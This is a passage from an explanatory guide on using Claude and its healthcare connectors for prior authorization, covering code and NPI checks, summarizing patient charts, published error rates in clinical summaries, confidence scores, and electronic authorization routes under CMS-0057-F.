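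An organization can measure the connector's effect on a sample of its own charts that two experienced coders have coded independently before resolving their differences. Claude then codes each chart twice, once with the connector and once without it, using the same model and instructions. The scorer should count nonexistent codes, category headings, unsupported codes and missed diagnoses separately. If the connector removes only the first two, overall accuracy will rise, but unsupported codes and missed diagnoses will remain. Those errors require reading the chart, and a billing system's automatic checks are least likely to catch them.

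### Procedure codes without a connector

A request for outpatient care also needs a CPT or HCPCS code for the service. Anthropic released no connector for these codes and did not explain why, but licensing is a likely reason. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish the ICD-10 codes, but the American Medical Association owns the copyright in CPT. CMS makes visitors to its website accept the association's license terms before they see CPT codes in its publications.

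For each code, *Subskill 1* has Claude open the CMS search page for Medicare's physician fee schedule, a price list for physicians' services. Claude checks there whether the code is valid and active and what it describes. If Claude cannot validate a code, the skill recommends leaving the request pending until the provider clarifies the code.

A failed code lookup can hold up a correct request. The website may return the license screen instead of the code, and a program that reads only the page text could report that the code wasn't found. Medicare also prices home oxygen equipment on a different schedule, so an equipment code can be correct even if it's missing from the physician schedule. A successful lookup shows only that the code is on the list. Medicare can price a service and still refuse to cover it for a particular patient.

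Most payers already keep a licensed CPT list in their claims system, and connecting Claude to that list would be more reliable. Until then, the skill should record "could not check" separately from "invalid", and send the provider a question only when a code is marked "invalid".

### What an NPI match proves

The NPI connector has one tool that checks a number's format and another that looks it up in the registry. The format check is only arithmetic and doesn't contact a database. It doubles every other digit of the first nine, starting from the right, then adds all the resulting digits and a constant of 24. The tenth digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. For 123456789, the digits add up to 43 and the constant brings the total to 67, so the tenth digit must be 3.

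This catches any single mistyped digit. But 1234567893 would pass even if CMS had never assigned it to anyone, so staff should not accept a format check as verification. (One of the sample skill's two placeholder NPIs, 1234567890, fails the formula.)

The registry lookup shows whether the NPI is active and returns the provider's name, credentials, specialty, license numbers and addresses. A reviewer can compare these with the request and spot a wrong name or an unlikely specialty. But Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* acknowledges that the information is self-reported. CMS warns that an NPI does not ensure that a provider is licensed or credentialed, enroll the provider in a health plan, or guarantee payment.

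One of Anthropic's sample prompts asks Claude to look up an NPI and say whether the provider is "actively licensed". The registry can't establish that, because it may list a license number for a doctor whose license the state has since suspended. The state licensing board can confirm whether a license is active, and the payer's own records show whether the doctor is in its network. In the skill, `provider_verified` means only that the registry lookup succeeded, and a payer might rename it `npi_active` so that nobody takes it to mean more than that.

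### Finding a paper and checking what it supports

PubMed is useful when a coverage rule depends on published research, as Group III of the oxygen policy does. The letter names cluster headaches as one example, but other conditions may qualify. A practice requesting oxygen for another condition in a patient with normal readings has to find studies showing that oxygen helps. Practices also need published studies for appeals.

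Claude can first check whether a cited paper exists by matching its authors, journal, year and page to a PubMed record. This guards against invented references. If only some of the details match, Claude should report the mismatch instead of substituting the closest match.

The second check takes more reading. Suppose the request says that oxygen relieves a patient's symptoms at a saturation of 95%, and cites a real trial in which everyone started below 88%. The citation is accurate, but the trial doesn't support the claim for this patient. A reviewer has to compare the trial's condition, oxygen levels, treatment and measured outcome with those in the request. For example, a trial may have found that oxygen improved blood readings without finding that it relieved symptoms.

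Claude often has to make that comparison without the full paper. According to Anthropic's *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude*, PubMed Central, the archive that supplies full texts, has about 8 million articles, less than a quarter of the number PubMed lists. For the rest, Claude may have only an abstract, which can leave out who was excluded or how many patients dropped out. The instructions should require Claude to state whether it read the abstract or the full text, and to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the decision depends on a detail missing from the abstract, someone has to get the full paper.

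Search terms can also bias the results. A search for "studies showing oxygen helps" will tend to find favorable studies, so a second search should look for trials that found no benefit. The connector's tool for finding related articles starts from a paper and may bring up research that reached a different conclusion.

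## Summarizing a patient's record

Once Claude has found a coverage rule, it needs accurate facts about the patient to apply it. In the home oxygen example, a reading of 89% put the patient in Group II. If Claude had copied the reading as 98%, it would have applied the right rule and still reached the wrong answer. Requests, reviews, appeals and message sorting all start from facts that a person or a model has taken from the record. The people who do the later steps often see only the summary, so they are unlikely to notice an error in it.

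Finding the facts is slow because hospital records are long and repetitive. The notes used in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) contain 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital stays, or about 580 sentences per stay, and a coverage decision may depend on three of them.

### Extracting facts from a short chart

Suppose the plan in the back scan example covers an MRI after at least six weeks of physical therapy in the past six months without meaningful improvement. It also covers one immediately if the patient has leg weakness or has lost bladder control. Both the rule and this chart are invented:

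| Date (2026) | Document | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Office visit | Low back pain into left leg. No leg weakness. Will start physical therapy next week. |
| 10 March | Therapy evaluation | Pain 7/10. Plan two visits a week. |
| 24 April | Therapy discharge note | 12 visits since 10 March. Pain 7/10. No meaningful improvement. |
| 5 May | Office visit | Pain unchanged. No leg weakness or loss of bladder control. Will start physical therapy next week. Order MRI. |

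The patient qualifies, because therapy lasted six weeks and three days and didn't help. But the doctor copied a sentence from the March note into the May note, where it is no longer true. A careful summary takes six steps:

1. **Fix the question.** Here it is whether the record shows six weeks of unsuccessful therapy since 5 November 2025, or either of the two urgent signs. "Summarize this chart" leaves Claude to guess what matters.
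2. **Gather the documents.** Staff list what they have by date and type, along with what they would expect to have. A separate clinic may hold the therapy notes.
3. **Extract dated facts with their sources.** Each fact needs the date of the event (which may differ from the date of the note), the document and page, and the exact words. Quoting the words makes it harder to lose a "no".
4. **Reconcile conflicts.** The May note has therapy still to come, while the discharge note has it finished. Claude should report both. The therapist's own note is better evidence of the therapy than a doctor's later mention, even though the doctor's note is newer.
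5. **List what is missing.** "Not found in the documents supplied" is a different finding from "did not happen", and the summary should keep them apart.
6. **Check the originals.** A person opens the source of every fact that decides a criterion, then searches the chart for relevant facts that the summary left out. Checking only the facts in the summary can't reveal an omission.

*Subskill 1* of the sample prior authorization skill has Claude extract the main complaint, diagnoses, findings, earlier treatments with their dates and outcomes, and the doctor's reasoning. However, the file it saves has no field for the document or page each fact came from. If a payer adds one, its reviewers won't have to search the PDFs for the source.

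### General summaries and summaries for a set of criteria

A general summary of the invented chart might read: "Patient with low back pain into the left leg, managed conservatively. Symptoms persist and an MRI is planned." All of it is true, but a reviewer can't use it to decide the request. A summary written for the plan's criteria would look like this:

| Criterion | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
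| Six weeks of therapy | 12 visits, 10 March to 24 April | Therapy discharge note |
| No meaningful improvement | Pain 7/10 at start and end | Both therapy notes |
| Leg weakness | Absent on 3 March and 5 May | Office visits |
| Loss of bladder control | Absent on 5 May | Office visit |
| Conflict | 5 May note lists therapy as not yet started | Office visit |

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten emergency and primary care physicians at UC San Diego who tried a summary tool from Epic, a maker of health record systems. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave it the same instructions for every user. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant. Another, who wanted to know about a colonoscopy, got a list that included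 bunions and chicken pox. Kahl and colleagues think the uniform instructions contributed to the omissions, because the two specialties need different facts. They did not test separate instructions for each specialty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A summary limited to the plan's criteria can also be too narrow. It might leave out, for example, an MRI the patient had at another hospital in April. The instructions should therefore ask for anything else relevant to the request, including evidence against it.

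The order of steps in the skill makes it harder for Claude to summarize a record around the policy criteria. Under the skill's closing notes, Claude should focus on extracting the facts those criteria require, but it extracts the clinical facts in step 3, before it retrieves the detailed criteria in step 4. A payer can fix this by swapping the two steps.

### Five kinds of error

An invented fact, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the record. An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out. A wrong date places a real event at the wrong time, and a lost negation makes an absent finding appear present. A copied-forward error is an outdated or mistaken statement that a clinician carried over from an earlier note and that the summary repeats.

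| Error | What the summary contains | Likely effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Steroid injections gave no relief" | The patient appears to have tried more treatment |
| Omission | No mention of the therapy discharge note | The therapy requirement appears unmet |
| Wrong date | "Therapy from 10 to 24 March" | Six weeks of therapy become two |
| Lost negation | "Leg weakness and loss of bladder control" | The patient appears to need an urgent scan |
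| Copied-forward error | "Therapy will begin next week" | The doctor appears to have ordered the scan too early |

Similar errors occur with real models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) lists a summary that reported a negative eye-movement test as positive. Another error concerned acetaminophen that a clinician had ordered but the patient never received. A payer could count that order as a treatment the patient had tried.

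Invented reasons are harder to spot than invented events. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, one summary said a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was raised because the disease had become less well controlled. The record showed that the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet. A quick check would probably have missed the error because the dose increase was real. If an insurance policy covered a newer drug only after an older one had failed, the invented reason could make the patient seem to qualify.

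Even a careful reviewer can miss an error copied forward from an earlier note, because the summary matches the chart. To catch it, the reviewer has to compare the statement with other notes from around the same date.

### How one omission changes the decision

The skill has Claude mark each criterion as met, not met or insufficient. Claude should mark the therapy requirement as met if it has the therapy discharge note. If that note is missing, the most recent mention of therapy is the copied sentence in the May note, and Claude could reasonably conclude that therapy hasn't started. The payer might then deny a scan that its own policy covers, and the practice would have to appeal using a document the payer already had.

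The right response depends on why the therapy is missing from the summary. If the practice never sent the note, the payer should ask for it. If Claude overlooked the note, a new extraction would fix the problem, and asking the practice would waste several days. If the patient never went to therapy, the requirement is unmet.

A summary can also mislead by including only part of a treatment. In a trial of MedAgentBrief, Stanford University's tool for drafting hospital discharge summaries, one draft recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was preventive, for an unrelated condition (Stanford University, 2026). One physician thought the omission could cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk. Someone deciding coverage from such a summary could think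 the finished treatment was still going on.

### How often summaries contain errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed audits. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 setups on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained invented content. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained relevant information that the notes left out.

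Because a note has many sentences, those rates work out to about 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. The doctors judged 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. Lost or false negations made up 30% of the invented sentences.

Other studies used different units, so their rates can't be ranked against each other:

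| Study | Unit | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Williams and colleagues | Share of GPT-4 summaries affected | 42% | 47% |
| Stanford University | Share of 100 summaries affected | 2% | 25% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |

Some of the gap also comes from study design. The inventions that Williams and colleagues list in emergency summaries include 15 cases in which the model filled in words that had been blacked out of the original notes. A payer working with complete records wouldn't see that error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, says published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which had tested their system on data from another institution or population.

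Omissions outnumber inventions in all four rows of the table, though, and they are harder for a reviewer to spot. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a related study of AI tools that write visit notes, found that the tools most often left out social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. A coverage criterion can depend on any of these, as one does on the normal leg strength in the fictional chart.

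Instructions also affect the error rate. Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions to ask for all important negative findings and to mark a problem's status as unknown when the transcript didn't give it. Over the same 25 transcripts, serious omissions fell from 24 to 10 and serious inventions from 4 to 1.

Another of their results complicates the procedure above. When they had GPT-4 break the transcript into short facts before writing the note, serious inventions rose to 25 and serious omissions to 47. This is probably because the facts lost their context, although the experiment did not test that. Keeping the exact quotation and the original document available at every step should reduce the risk, but an organization should compare both methods on its own charts before choosing one.

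### Discharge summaries by physicians and by models

Physicians also make mistakes in summaries, so a model's error count is more useful when compared with theirs. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries from physicians and a model for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Practical Reviews' *Potential for LLMs to Aid Clinicians by Drafting Discharge Summary Narratives* identifies the model as ChatGPT-4. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing which ones the model had written. They rated overall quality about the same but found 2.91 errors per model summary and 1.82 per physician summary. The model's summaries were shorter and less complete. Potential harm was low for both, at 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for physicians on a scale from 0 to 7.

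Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a similar pattern with a newer model. Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries. The AI-generated ones were unedited drafts from an Epic tool that ran GPT-4o. They were about as correct as the physicians' summaries but again less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

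A discharge summary is written to inform the next clinician about what happened in the hospital. Some details that hardly matter for that purpose, such as the exact dates of physical therapy, can lead an insurer to deny a coverage request if they are missing. Equal quality ratings in these studies therefore don't show that a model's summary is good enough for prior authorization.

### Tools that answer questions about a chart

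Some hospitals now let staff query a patient's record directly. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford opened to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. A sample of 719 summaries had an estimated 0.73 invented statements and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) per summary. Half of the summaries had no more than one such error. The estimates do not include omissions. A manual review during the pilot found that most of the tool's errors involved numbers, the order of events, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

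Duke University's tool, Scout, gives each statement a citation that links to the source passage in the record. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 staff members each complete ten chart-review tasks, five with Scout and five with only the record system. The typical time per task was 6.0 minutes with Scout, including time spent waiting for answers, and 9.7 minutes without it. Senior physicians who didn't know which method the staff had used rated the results with Scout at least as accurate and complete as those without it.

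Duke's small trial of its own tool is the best evidence here that a model can save time on chart review without lowering quality, but the staff in it were told to verify their work. Shah and colleagues worry that people will check less as they get used to such tools, and they recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. A payer could track the same thing for its reviewers.

Most of these studies that name the model behind the summaries used a version of GPT-4. Newer models, including current versions of Claude, may well make fewer errors. Anthropic gave no accuracy figure for record summaries when it launched Claude for Healthcare, so an organization has to measure the error rate itself.

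### Checking a summary automatically

Software can check a summary by splitting it into statements, finding related passages in the record and using a second model to judge whether those passages support each statement. Gao and colleagues tested this method on Scout, with GPT-4.1 as the checker, and then reviewed five summaries by hand. The checker had passed 170 statements, all correctly. Of the 17 it flagged, 11 were supported by the record. The genuine problems included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

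On that small sample, the checker was a useful filter because a person had to review only 17 statements instead of 187. But its raw count of errors was far too high. Stanford's figures for ChatEHR come from a similar method that used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker, so they may also overstate errors.

Automatic checks for omissions are harder to build, because the software must first determine which facts belong in the summary. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict this from summaries that clinicians had written. Their program picks the 100 most important sentences in a patient's notes and has a language model look for each one in the new summary. In 24 of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two physicians independently confirmed at least one meaningful omission that the program had found. The physicians saw only suspected omissions, each with a short explanation by a model, which may have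 made them more likely to agree. The study also didn't measure how many omissions the program missed.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether such flags help clinicians. Clinicians reviewing summaries without flags found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinicians and the software together caught 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves found only 60.3%, so they passed over many omissions the software had flagged. Long records also produced many flags. In two sets of hospital records, the software marked more than 60% of the source sentences for review, which saves little over reading the chart.

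Prior authorization makes the task easier in one respect, because the coverage criteria already define which facts matter. A payer could have Claude search the documents a second time for evidence for and against each criterion, without showing it the first summary, and send any differences to a reviewer. None of these studies tested that method, and it wouldn't catch a mistake that Claude makes both times.

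### Claude's confidence score

Claude gives its extractions confidence scores and averages them. If the average is below 60%, it warns the user and lists the weak areas. The user can then continue, ask for more documents or stop. The skill's instructions don't explain how Claude should arrive at each score or why the limit is 60%.

No study described here tested whether a model's stated confidence in facts from a chart tracks its errors. Asgari and colleagues caution that language models can produce false text with high confidence. Bedi and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They consider the scores from existing error detectors uncalibrated, meaning that a given score doesn't correspond to a known risk of error, so they set the cutoffs using documents with labeled errors. With these cutoffs, their software flagged 88% of the invented sentences that clinicians had identified in 46 documents.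 However, those scores came from a second model that compared the summary with the record, not from a model rating its own work.

Averaging can also hide a low-scoring or missing fact. If Claude scores nine facts at 95% and the therapy dates at 20%, the average is 87.5% and no warning appears, even though the decision depends on those dates. A fact that Claude overlooked gets no score at all, so a summary that omits the therapy discharge note could still have a very high average.

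A payer can test the scores by having staff check a few hundred extracted facts against the originals and comparing error rates at different score levels. If facts scored above 90% are wrong about as often as facts scored around 60%, the score doesn't help staff decide what to check. Until a payer has run this test, it should not shorten a review because of a high score. A deciding fact without a quotation and page number, two conflicting notes, and an expected document missing from the file are all more dependable reasons for a closer look.

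## Preparing a prior authorization request on the provider's side

Before sending a prior authorization request, a practice can check the file against the payer's criteria. If a document is missing, staff may be able to get it with one phone call, instead of finding out days later when the payer pends or denies the request. Claude can do much of the reading and drafting, but none of the connectors in Anthropic's January release can submit a request.

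| Step | What Claude can do | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the service needs approval | Search the payer's published list | Confirm the patient's plan and get the payer's current answer |
| Get the criteria | Look up Medicare's rules and read any criteria that staff supply | Obtain the plan's own or licensed criteria |
| Match the criteria to the chart | Quote dated evidence for and against each one | Open the source of every deciding fact |
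| Fill the gaps | List what is missing and draft messages asking for it | Get the documents and put clinical questions to the doctor |
| Submit | Draft the form and a short statement | Check the final version and send it |
| Track | Draft replies to the payer's questions | Watch for the decision and answer in time |

### An MRI request with one document missing

In the invented back scan case, the plan covers the MRI after six weeks of unsuccessful physical therapy. The practice is preparing the request on 5 May 2026. It has its two office notes and the therapy clinic's evaluation from 10 March, but the clinic hasn't sent its discharge note of 24 April.

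Staff first check whether the plan requires approval for this scan. They can't use Medicare's coverage database for this, because it contains conditions for coverage, not each private plan's list of services that need approval. Payers publish those lists, but an old copy can be wrong. Humana, for example, has dropped the requirement for some MRIs and CT scans.

If the scan does need approval, staff give Claude the plan's criteria and the file, and ask for the evidence on each point:

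| Criterion | Evidence in the practice's file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of therapy | Evaluation on 10 March, with a plan for two visits a week | End date and attendance missing |
| No meaningful improvement | "Pain unchanged" on 5 May | Therapist's assessment missing |
| Leg weakness or loss of bladder control, either of which would justify an immediate scan | Both absent on 5 May | Does not apply |
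| Conflict | The 5 May note has therapy starting "next week" | Question for the doctor |

The file shows that the therapist evaluated the patient on 10 March, but not that the patient attended any sessions afterward. Because the patient had the same pain on 5 May, exactly eight weeks later, Claude might wrongly write that eight weeks of therapy had failed. The instructions should have Claude report the end date of therapy as missing and name the document that would supply it.

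Claude can draft a message asking the clinic for the discharge note, but someone at the practice has to send it and make sure the note arrives. The note completes the evidence for the therapy requirement. If it had shown only three visits, the request would not be ready, and the doctor would have to decide whether the patient should finish therapy or needed the scan now for some other reason.

The doctor also has to correct the sentence about therapy starting next week, which came from the March note, because a payer's reviewer could deny the request over it. Claude can point out the conflict, but the doctor should make the correction, as a dated addition that leaves the original text visible.

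The diagnosis code may need a similar check. M54.42 means low back pain with sciatica on the left side, but the notes mention only pain into the left leg. Before using that code, staff should ask whether the doctor has diagnosed sciatica.

Claude can then fill in the form and draft a statement for the reviewer, such as "Physical therapy: 12 visits, 10 March to 24 April 2026. Pain 7/10 at start and end. See therapy discharge note." The reviewer can check a short statement like this more quickly than a long letter. A staff member compares the statement with the attachments and sends the request.

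The patient loses some time while staff wait for the note, but a complete request may get a faster answer. Humana's commitment to decide at least 95% of electronic requests within one business day applies only to complete ones. If the scan is urgent, staff should send the request at once and tell the payer which document will follow.

After sending the request, staff record the date and the payer's reference number, and set a reminder for the decision deadline. They should also count approvals, denials and reversals. In Physicians Practice's *Prior authorization a year after the insurer pledge* (2026), Colin Banas, chief medical officer of the prescribing software company DrFirst, advises practices to track these now so they can tell in 2027 whether electronic requests made a difference. A practice that uses Claude should also count how often payers ask for a missing document, since better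 preparation should reduce that number first.

### Running Anthropic's review skill before submission

Anthropic wrote its sample prior authorization skill for payers' reviewers, but a practice can run the same checks on its own request. Scripps AI Enablement's catalog entry, *prior-auth-review*, lists this among the skill's main uses. According to the entry, the skill flags missing documents, coding errors and likely reasons for denial.

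The skill needs some changes for this purpose:

- Give Claude only the documents the practice plans to send. If it can read the whole chart, it may count evidence that the payer will never see.
- Supply the payer's own criteria. Scripps AI Enablement warns users to check each payer's current rules.
- Replace the approve, pend and deny outcomes in the rubric with ones that staff can act on, such as "ready to send", "document missing" and "question for the doctor".
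- Stop after the assessment. The remaining instructions record a payer's decision and write a letter to the provider.

The privacy limits are the same as for a payer, so a practice should start with invented cases. The MRI file is a good first test. Claude should mark the therapy requirement as insufficient without the discharge note and as met with it. If Claude marks the requirement as met both times, it is probably inferring the therapy from the dates.

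Even when the check works, the payer may deny a request marked "ready to send", because it may use a different rubric or its reviewer may read the evidence differently. Over a few months, a practice can compare Claude's warnings with the payers' questions and denials. The comparison also shows how often staff sought a document that no payer wanted.

### The electronic route from January 2027

The federal rule that made insurers publish their 2025 results, CMS-0057-F, also changes how practices can send requests. By 1 January 2027, the payers it covers must offer an application programming interface (API), a software connection through which a provider's record system can exchange information directly with the payer's. CMS's *Prior Authorization Application Programming Interface Workflow* describes three exchanges:

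| Exchange | How it works | In the MRI case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD) | The payer reports whether the service needs approval | The doctor enters the order and learns that it does |
| Documentation Templates and Rules (DTR) | The payer supplies a questionnaire, and software fills in what it can from the record | The form asks for the dates and results of therapy |
| Prior Authorization Support (PAS) | The provider sends the request, and the payer returns its decision | Staff send the answers with the discharge note and can check the status later |

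The rule requires FHIR and some related standards, but CMS only recommends the technical guides that define these exchanges. A payer could therefore comply without following the guides, but it might be harder to connect to.

Even with the questionnaire, the software cannot fill in the end date if the therapy clinic keeps the discharge note in a separate system. A company pilot with prescriptions gives some idea of how often such gaps occur. DrFirst (2026) reported that its AI filled in 63% of question sets from patient data without edits by a clinician. The share rose above 90% when clinicians answered a question about something missing from the chart. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure completed forms, not correct answers or approvals.

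CMS-0057-F covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and individual plans sold on the federal marketplace. It does not cover employers' plans, and the 2027 requirement excludes drugs, although CMS proposed in April 2026 to add them. Amy Trainor, chief information officer of the Louisiana hospital system Ochsner Health, expects the rule to apply to 50–60% of Ochsner's requests, according to TechTarget's *Prior authorization automation hinges on human connection*. Most practices will have to keep a portal or fax procedure for requests the rule doesn't cover.

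Providers have duties under the rule too. Physicians Practice reports that Medicare's performance program for clinicians will add a measure of electronic prior authorization in 2027. CMS has proposed making a similar measure mandatory for hospitals in 2028.

Not everyone will be ready, probably. In March, Pennic (2026) reported in *The Prior Auth Panic* that providers were stalling, citing a February survey by the health data group WEDI. In November, federal agencies offered payers and providers a virtual environment for testing their connections (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization*). Banas expects the main failures to be on the payers' or software vendors' side, which would send practices back to phone calls and faxes. A practice can at least ask its record system's vendor now which exchanges will work in January and with which payers.

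### Epic's August 2026 launch

On 17 August 2026, the record system company Epic announced that the first of the exchanges, CRD, was live at four health systems: Ochsner Health, Froedtert ThedaCare Health, Denver Health and Summit Health. The four had started using it more than five months before the January deadline. They could check requirements with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, and 16 more payers were testing the connection.

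Staff run the check when they place an order or before they schedule an appointment. Epic says health systems previously kept their own lists of each insurer's requirements, which took time to maintain and caused delays when out of date. If a service needs no approval, treatment can now start immediately.

For the MRI, the tool would replace only the first step of the procedure. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) notes that it does not yet assemble the evidence of medical necessity or submit it. The answer also depends on the accuracy of the payer's data. Epic repeats the query as the appointment approaches, which should catch rule changes made after the doctor places the order, but not rules the payer has entered incorrectly.

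Epic also plans to automate the later steps. Ryan Bohochik, its vice president of value-based care, told Fierce Healthcare (*Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live*) that AI could interpret a payer's requirements and search the record to see whether the patient meets them. Epic's competitor Oracle already lists an AI agent for this in *Intelligent Prior Authorization 26.04*, along with support for all three exchanges.

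These features overlap with what a practice might build with Claude, so it should find out what its record system will soon include before starting its own project. A separate Claude tool makes more sense for payers without a connection and for outside records that arrive as PDFs.

### Agents that operate payer websites

Some companies are also testing computer-use agents, which use existing websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. In November 2026, CVS Health, Cigna and the healthcare software companies Abridge and Ambience were testing such agents with OpenAI, according to *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026). The agents work in record systems and payer portals on tasks that include referrals and prior authorizations.

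The advantage of having an agent use the payer's portal is that the payer doesn't have to build anything. An agent could log in to the portal of an employer's plan that CMS-0057-F does not cover, enter the MRI request and attach the discharge note. With an API, both sides have to build and test a connection first.

Where both routes work, an API is a better choice than a portal because it moves data more reliably. An API sends the therapy end date in a labeled field, while an agent using a portal has to find the right box on a page that the payer may redesign at any time. The agent could also attach another patient's note or mistake a saved draft for a submitted request. A practice that tries a portal agent should have a person check the completed form before the agent submits it, and should save the payer's confirmation number.

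CVS Health and Cigna are pursuing both methods. CVS owns Aetna, one of the first insurers in Epic's launch, and Cigna (2026) planned to offer electronic prior authorization for radiology through Epic this year. Cigna works with OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also uses Anthropic's models.

### The Humana and Ochsner pilot

*Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 4 December 2026) reported that the two organizations were testing AI inside Ochsner's record system and prior authorization workflow. They aim to "largely automate" the request process, and Humana is already talking with other interested health systems. Unlike an agent that works through a portal, this design involves the payer directly and puts the AI where most of the patient's evidence is.

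"Largely" is vague, and the companies' other figures don't reliably clarify it. In November, Humana and the record system company athenahealth expanded electronic requests to more than 180,000 clinicians, with over 70% resolved "touch-free", according to Pennic (2026), in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians*. To compare that with another program, a hospital would need to know whether the 70% includes orders that turned out not to need approval.

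Ochsner also had a good deal of automation before the pilot. In 2021, Epic and Humana named it as one of the first systems that would use their electronic prior authorization. The AMA's *With the EHR, half of prior authorizations get instant approval* (2024) reports that half of Ochsner's requests got instant approval. That probably means half of its electronic requests, because TechTarget reported in 2026 that only about 30% of Ochsner's Humana requests were electronic.

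Ochsner's specialty pharmacy uses a different AI tool, from the startup Latent Health, which predicts the documents a drug request will need and finds the evidence in the chart. MedCity News' *Ochsner Health Scales AI Tool After Its Cuts Prior Authorization Time* (2025) reports that these requests take four to five minutes. The pharmacy's result doesn't show how well the Humana pilot works.

Whichever model the pilot uses, its results will depend partly on the electronic link that Ochsner and Humana already had. A hospital thinking of copying the pilot should ask how many requests go out without staff edits, how often Humana still asks for more documents, and how many requests Humana denies. It should compare each figure with the same figure for electronic requests that Ochsner sent to Humana before adding the AI.

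## Reviewing a prior authorization request step by step

A payer's reviewer asks much the same questions about a request as the practice did before sending it, but works mainly from the documents the practice sent, and the outcome of the review determines whether the plan will pay. Anthropic's sample prior authorization skill divides this work into two stages. In the first, Claude checks the request, compares it with a coverage policy and recommends a decision. In the second, a person confirms or changes the recommendation, and Claude writes a letter to the provider. Anthropic labels the skill a demo, and a payer should treat it as one. The procedure is sensible overall, but some of the steps don't connect and some of the files contradict each other.

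The skill comes with an invented practice case. A CT scan has found a 12 mm nodule, or small lump, in the upper part of a patient's right lung. Six months earlier it measured 8 mm. The doctor wants a biopsy, which means taking a piece of the nodule to test for cancer.

### Taking in the request

The reviewer starts by uploading the documents. The sample folder has the request form, clinical notes, a CT report, laboratory results and lung function tests.

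From these, Claude records the patient's name, member ID, birth date and state, along with the service, the procedure and diagnosis codes, and the ordering doctor's NPI. The form in *Subskill 1* has no field for the type of insurance, so Claude may not know whether Medicare's rules apply. The form also lists the diagnosis codes without marking which one is the main reason for the service. Adding a field for each takes a few minutes and prevents two of the errors described below.

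The skill does not check whether the patient is still a member of the plan or whether the plan requires approval for the service. The payer has to confirm both before the review starts. Otherwise, Claude could recommend approving a biopsy for someone whose coverage ended last month.

Claude may not resume an interrupted review correctly. It saves `assessment.json` at the end of the first stage and marks it complete, but the main instruction file tells Claude to offer to resume only incomplete assessments. Read literally, this means a reviewer who stops between the two stages won't get the offer. If Claude did find an unfinished assessment, the instructions would send Claude straight to the decision stage. A separate folder for each request, and a rule that Claude resumes at the first unfinished step, would fix both problems.

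### Checking the doctor, the codes and the policy

Claude looks up the doctor's NPI, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy at the same time, because none depends on another's result. It then checks the procedure codes one by one on the CMS website. If the NPI or a code fails, the reviewer can correct it and try again, continue knowing that Claude will recommend pending the request, or stop.

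Anthropic's main instruction file calls the procedure in the sample case a "CT-guided lung biopsy" in one place and a "CT-guided transbronchial lung biopsy" in another. In a typical CT-guided biopsy, the doctor passes a needle through the chest wall, while in a transbronchial biopsy the doctor reaches the nodule through the airways. The two have different procedure codes, and a lookup would accept a valid code for the wrong procedure.

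The route can also affect whether the biopsy is appropriate. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes expert ratings of procedures for specific kinds of patients. For a growing nodule near the edge of the lung in a patient at high risk from surgery, the ACR's *Radiologic Management of Pulmonary Nodules and Masses* rates a needle biopsy "Usually Appropriate" and a biopsy through the airways only "May Be Appropriate". The ratings are reversed for a smoker whose first screening scan found a nodule near the center of the chest. A reviewer should therefore find out which biopsy the doctor ordered before relying on any code check.

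### Marking each criterion

Next, Claude extracts the clinical facts and retrieves the policy's detailed criteria. An error in the extraction carries into every later step. For each criterion, Claude looks for evidence among the facts, assigns a label of MET, NOT_MET or INSUFFICIENT, and adds a confidence score.

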